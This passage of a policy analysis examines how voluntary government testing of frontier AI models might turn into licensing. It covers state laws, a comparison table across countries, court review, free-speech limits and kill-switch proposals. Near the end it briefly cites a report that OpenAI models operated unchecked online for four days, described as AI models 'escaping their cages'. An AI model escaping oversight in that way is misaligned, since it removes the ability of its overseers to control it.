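SB 1047 would not have created a licence either. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to hire auditors, maintain the ability to shut a model down completely, and refrain from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would have judged that risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they judged it badly. The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have considered the bill too burdensome at the time.

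In his veto message, Newsom warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Lyons and Chilson later used the same phrase, but for a different complaint. If anything, Newsom's argument supports wider regulation.

A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Its main duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations that had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers,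 but it does not give the state the power to approve or block a release.

New York's RAISE Act became milder before the governor signed it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

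Attempts to require outside evaluation fared no better. The requirement was in New York's original bill but was dropped after fierce opposition. California's senators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so a developer there only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

Illinois kept the requirement for independent safety audits in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center calls it the only state law to require them. The auditors are private, and a developer does not need their approval to release a model, but the law is stricter than the two that came before it. The milder laws of 2025 do not prove that state regulation has settled at that level, because legislators in one state may weaken a bill to get it passed and those in another may still go further.

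State laws can also affect what developers do in other states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply everywhere with the strictest common standard, as many companies did with the EU's data protection rules, because running separate systems for separate markets is expensive. If they do, Illinois's audits could become a national requirement in practice without action by Congress, though they would still not be a licence.

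### What did become binding

In these places, publishing safety frameworks went from voluntary to compulsory, but government testing did not. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would identify and manage severe risks. Twenty companies eventually signed. California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers 16 months after the summit, and New York and Illinois followed.

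CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four duties in all of them: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. It also found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that mirror what companies already do became law. In 2023, Thierer warned of voluntary guidelines gradually turning into regulation. That is roughly what happened, but the change stopped at the first binding step, compulsory disclosure, with Illinois's private audits as the main exception.

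The promises may not have caused the laws. According to CSIS, the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on European, state and voluntary rules between 2023 and 2025, and as a result the rules came to look alike. CSIS traces much of the common approach to Biden's 2023 order, which came before the Seoul commitments. Companies also had good reason to prefer a law that required what they were already doing.

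Britain, Japan and Singapore, where testing stayed voluntary, have testing institutes but none of the leading American or Chinese developers. If they demand too much of a foreign company, they may get its model late. The United States can impose export controls on the developers themselves. Liu's point about leverage therefore applies to countries as well as to federal agencies, and British restraint is a poor guide to what the US government would do. China, which also has its frontier developers at home, required approval from an early stage.

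The table groups these governments by the path they took. A developer needs permission before release only in China.

| Path | Place | What was voluntary | What became binding | Does release need permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing became approval | No clear case outside the US | — | — | — |
| Approval introduced directly | China | No voluntary testing stage; safety commitments came in 2024 | Algorithm filing from 2022, security assessment from 2023 | Yes, in practice, for public services |
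| Approval introduced directly | India | No testing programme at the time | A permission request on March 1, 2024, withdrawn on March 15 | No longer |
| Binding duties without approval | European Union | A code of practice, published after the law | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Binding duties without approval | South Korea | Evaluation and certification | Risk management and reports for the largest systems | No |
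| Binding duties without approval | California and New York | Safety frameworks; outside evaluation still optional | Published frameworks and incident reports | No |
| Binding duties without approval | Illinois | Safety frameworks and outside evaluation | Published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits | No |
| Testing still voluntary | United Kingdom | Access for UK AISI before release | No frontier AI law; ministers proposed powers in a cyber bill | No |
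| Testing still voluntary | Japan | Evaluation guides | A 2025 law without penalties | No |
| Testing still voluntary | Singapore | Testing tools and pilots | No testing duty | No |

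## What could keep testing from becoming a licence?

Voluntary testing could become licensing through a new law, punishment under an existing one, open-ended delays, private requests, or pressure from customers and insurers. No safeguard blocks all of these routes, and several safeguards would make it harder for officials to stop a dangerous model quickly.

### A ban on approval requirements

Congress could bar federal agencies from requiring permission to release an AI model. A president can delete the disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the June 2026 order, and no company can enforce it. A statute would bind later presidents, and a developer could rely on it in court.

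A ban on licensing would have to cover powers that agencies already hold. A ban on new licensing schemes alone would not have prevented the export controls on Anthropic, which the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

Even a broad ban would let officials apply pressure through informal requests, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Purchasing rules and insurance could also favour tested models. A later Congress could repeal the ban, though it would have to do so openly.

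### Published criteria, deadlines and disclosure

If officials published their criteria, they could not quietly change the standard or apply different standards to different companies. They would still have to revise the criteria often. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in June that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. Each revision would give officials a chance to make the test stricter, but developers would see the change.

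Publishing the test criteria also makes it easier for voluntary testing to become a requirement in practice, because a court, an insurer or a purchasing office can refer to a public test much more readily than to a classified one. People who mainly fear political abuse should still want the criteria published, but those whose main worry is that the market will make testing unavoidable have more reason to hesitate.

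A deadline prevents testers from blocking a model through delay, provided the developer may release the model when time runs out. The deadline also needs a rule for what restarts the clock. Suppose a developer submits a model on June 1 under a 30-day limit, and the testers ask for more material on June 25. The developer can launch on July 1 if the clock keeps running, but must wait until July 25 if the request restarts it, and another request could delay the launch again. A deadline for the testers also does not bind other agencies. The Commerce Department, for example, restricted Fable three days after its launch.

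Private requests are harder to control. The public learned that officials had asked OpenAI for a limited launch partly because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A company that feared offending the government might have kept quiet, so the duty to disclose should fall on the officials. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the Commerce Department could publish the nature of the threat behind its order, the steps that would resolve it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. Officials could probably disclose that much without helping an attacker. But this duty would not cover cases where a company delays a launch because it expects a request that officials have not made.

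### Expiry dates and separate testers

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics compares the June order to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s proposal for encryption hardware that the government could unlock, and to that decade's export controls on encryption. He argues that a security measure can protect established companies and slow innovation long before anyone admits it. An expiry date would make Congress look at the results before continuing a testing programme, and would stop a later administration from inheriting it by default.

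Congress might renew the programme out of habit, though, and expiry dates can end protections that companies rely on. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information lapsed in 2025, and Congress renewed it only until September 30, 2026. Arnold & Porter warned that this could leave the legal protections for information unclear just as agencies were setting up the new AI framework. It would be safer to put the expiry date on the government's powers and make the confidentiality rules permanent.

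The government could also separate the people who test models from those who can punish companies. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, so a developer that hands over a model with its safeguards removed is giving evidence to a department that can restrict it. Separation would make volunteering less risky, but it would not have prevented the action against Fable, because the complaint came from Amazon.

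Complete separation would also defeat much of the purpose of testing. If testers discover that a model can shut down a power grid, they need to tell someone who can act. A narrower rule could let them report only findings above a stated level of danger, in writing and with a copy to the developer.

### What the courts can review

Court review protects companies most when an agency has to justify its decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows how much protection this can give. The company had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business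 with it.

On August 27, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it defended. The judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The judge also found that Hegseth's designation broke the statute he relied on and was "arbitrary and capricious", the Administrative Procedure Act's term for a decision without a reasoned basis.

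The ruling leaves the purchasing route open, since the judge accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier. The ruling may also be less useful to a company that quietly declines a test, because Anthropic's public criticism of the government made it easier to show that officials were retaliating against speech.

Export controls are much harder to challenge. The U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the APA, including its provisions on court review. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the power Congress gave them. *Contrary to National Security*, a commentary in a Columbia law journal, describes how FedEx lost an ultra vires case. FedEx might have done better under the APA, because an ultra vires claim succeeds only if officials clearly misread the statute.

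Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, had the same difficulty. The Commerce Department restricted American exports to it over allegations of forced labour, which the company denied (D.C. Circuit, 2022). The appeals court upheld a decision not to suspend the restriction (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022). Even in the California case, Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, though it lost few others.

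A challenge to the controls on Fable might have had a better chance than these, because the Commerce Department's reading of the law was so unusual. Legion, a litigation technology company, sued on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The legal question was whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it.

Legal scholars disagreed about how strong the government's case was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought its authority was at least plausible, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answers about cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful, because the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and users never see a model's weights or source code.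 The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But its own rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it.

The remote access bill, which the House passed in January, would largely settle this question in the department's favour. Unless the bill also provided for court review, it would make licensing easier and leave developers little chance to contest it.

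Courts may also act too late. The California court suspended the measures against Anthropic within about a month and gave its final judgment after six months. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so even a court as quick as California's would have acted after they ended.

### Would a licence need a new law?

A general licensing system would probably need a new statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, rely on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that requiring approval for AI models would raise the same issue.

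They found no existing agency with suitable powers. NIST can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. Like Ball and Frazier, they doubted that the Defense Production Act would be enough. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt dangerous AI development, and the paper supports restricting dangerous models. Their doubts about the government's authority carry some weight because that authority would help them get what they want.

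Even with a new law, an agency would normally need months to write the rules. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps could take 240 days, or 360 if a complex rule needed 180 days of comment, not counting drafting. Congress can shorten this process, and agencies can skip public comment for some military, foreign affairs and emergency rules.

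These limits mainly protect developers from a general rule. They did not stop the Commerce Department from sending Anthropic a letter that took effect immediately. Strict limits on formal rules could encourage officials to use letters and phone calls instead.

### Is releasing a model speech?

The First Amendment's rule against most prior restraint could limit even a licensing requirement that Congress had authorised. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the rule covers the release of software or AI models.

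The best-known precedent also concerned export controls. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program. An appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. The ruling is therefore not binding, though other courts have followed its reasoning.

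EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. It accepted that serious cyber risks might eventually justify limited regulation. Rozenshtein (2024) took the opposing view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that even an expert cannot read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, and that the weights' main purpose is to instruct a machine. Mark and Scher agree with Rozenshtein about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms.

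Rozenshtein left open the possibility that users have a free-speech claim. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody can read its machine code, and a restriction on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Most people use models over the internet and do not need the weights. The controls on Fable, however, did stop people from using the model, so a customer such as Legion may have a stronger free-speech argument than a developer that wants to publish weights. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* would leave the states very little power to regulate what models produce. Mark and Scher also think the text people create with a model is probably protected.

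They still think a licence could survive a court challenge. If a court treated it as a restraint on speech, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The last condition would rule out a close copy of drug approval, in which the company has to prove its product is safe.

A court might not require any of this if it considered the tests content-neutral. Testing whether a model can break into a computer looks more like regulating conduct than speech, but testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon is closer to regulating content. For that, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think national security could meet that standard, in which case the First Amendment would do more to shape a licensing system than to prevent one.

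It may also threaten milder rules. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. LawAI reported that in March a judge refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A different approach is to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this and gives the example of covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

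They doubt that a legal definition of a dangerous model can keep up with the technology. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, did better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but it was almost certainly trained with too little computing power to fall under California's SB 1047. If the law instead covered models that showed dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Developers also adjust and combine existing models, so it is often unclear whether the result counts as a new model.

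Rules for companies can avoid that question. A developer might report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and again before a particularly risky decision. Officials would then have no launch to approve or refuse.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out a licence, however. The duties they list range from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear power stations, which need operating licences and are constantly inspected. Licensing a company could give officials even more leverage than approving each model, because a developer that lost its licence would have to stop all its work.

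Companies might also try to avoid the rules. A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year could split into two firms that each spend $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good solution to the danger that smaller developers will eventually build models capable of helping with biological weapons.

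### Would a required certificate be a licence?

In June 2026 Ball proposed that the government license private auditors, now often called independent verification organisations, to inspect the largest developers. At first the auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety plan and how it controlled the use of AI to build better AI. Ball thinks private bodies could pay experts more, get computing power faster and win more trust abroad than a federal agency. The Great American AI Act contained a similar system.

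Ball allows for a compulsory version, in which the largest companies would need a certificate to take part in the AI industry. The certificate would be a licence to operate, even though a private auditor would issue it, because the government would decide who could audit and would shut out companies that failed. Nobody would have to approve each model, so it would not be preclearance.

In the voluntary version, a certificate might protect a company from some lawsuits or qualify it for government contracts. Ball expects that an uncertified developer would struggle to find insurance and that few large businesses would buy from it. He sees this pressure as an advantage of the plan. Whether it creates a de facto licence depends on the developer's customers. A company that sells mostly to consumers might manage without a certificate, but one that depends on banks and hospitals probably could not.

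Either version would be more predictable than the licensing Ball complained about in June, because each company would start with a standard it had written itself. A company could also change auditors if several were available. But companies might then choose the most lenient one, and officials could still apply pressure by threatening an auditor's licence. To prevent that pressure, auditors would need the right to challenge the loss of a licence in court, just as developers would need a way to challenge the loss of a certificate.

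### A temporary power to stop a model

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. Officials would have to disclose what they had done, the developer could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. These limits would apply whatever legal authority officials used, so officials could not avoid them by using export controls instead.

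The proposal does not specify how long a restriction could last or how quickly a court would have to rule. The congressional override might also achieve little, because Congress would ordinarily have to pass it as a law, and the president who imposed the restriction could veto it.

Strict limits could prevent officials from acting in time. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the argument for stopping access first and judging the technical merits afterwards in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Rep. Lieu pointed out in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from his office, that OpenAI's models had operated unchecked on the internet for four days during the Hugging Face incident. His AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident, according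 to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Four days is much less than some existing safeguards allow. Lawfare compared two laws on supply chain risks. One gives a company 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and access to a court. The other, which Hegseth used against Anthropic, requires no notice and bars court review if the government limits disclosure of its decision. The first would be too slow for a model that was already attacking computers, and the second invites the kind of abuse that the California judge found.

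Congress could instead let a restriction take effect immediately and end after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Fable on June 12, but it would have needed a judge's agreement to keep the controls in place for the last four days. A mistaken order would cost the developer up to two weeks of sales. The rule works for a model that a company runs on its own computers and can switch back on. With an open-weight model, officials would have to act before release.

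Preparation would also reduce the need for sweeping powers. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses Winter and Bullock's argument that governments should strengthen their institutions now, while the dangers of AI are still uncertain. A government with skilled testers and a rehearsed procedure could respond to a specific flaw without banning every foreign user. But a later administration would inherit the same staff and procedures, and could use them to run a licensing system.
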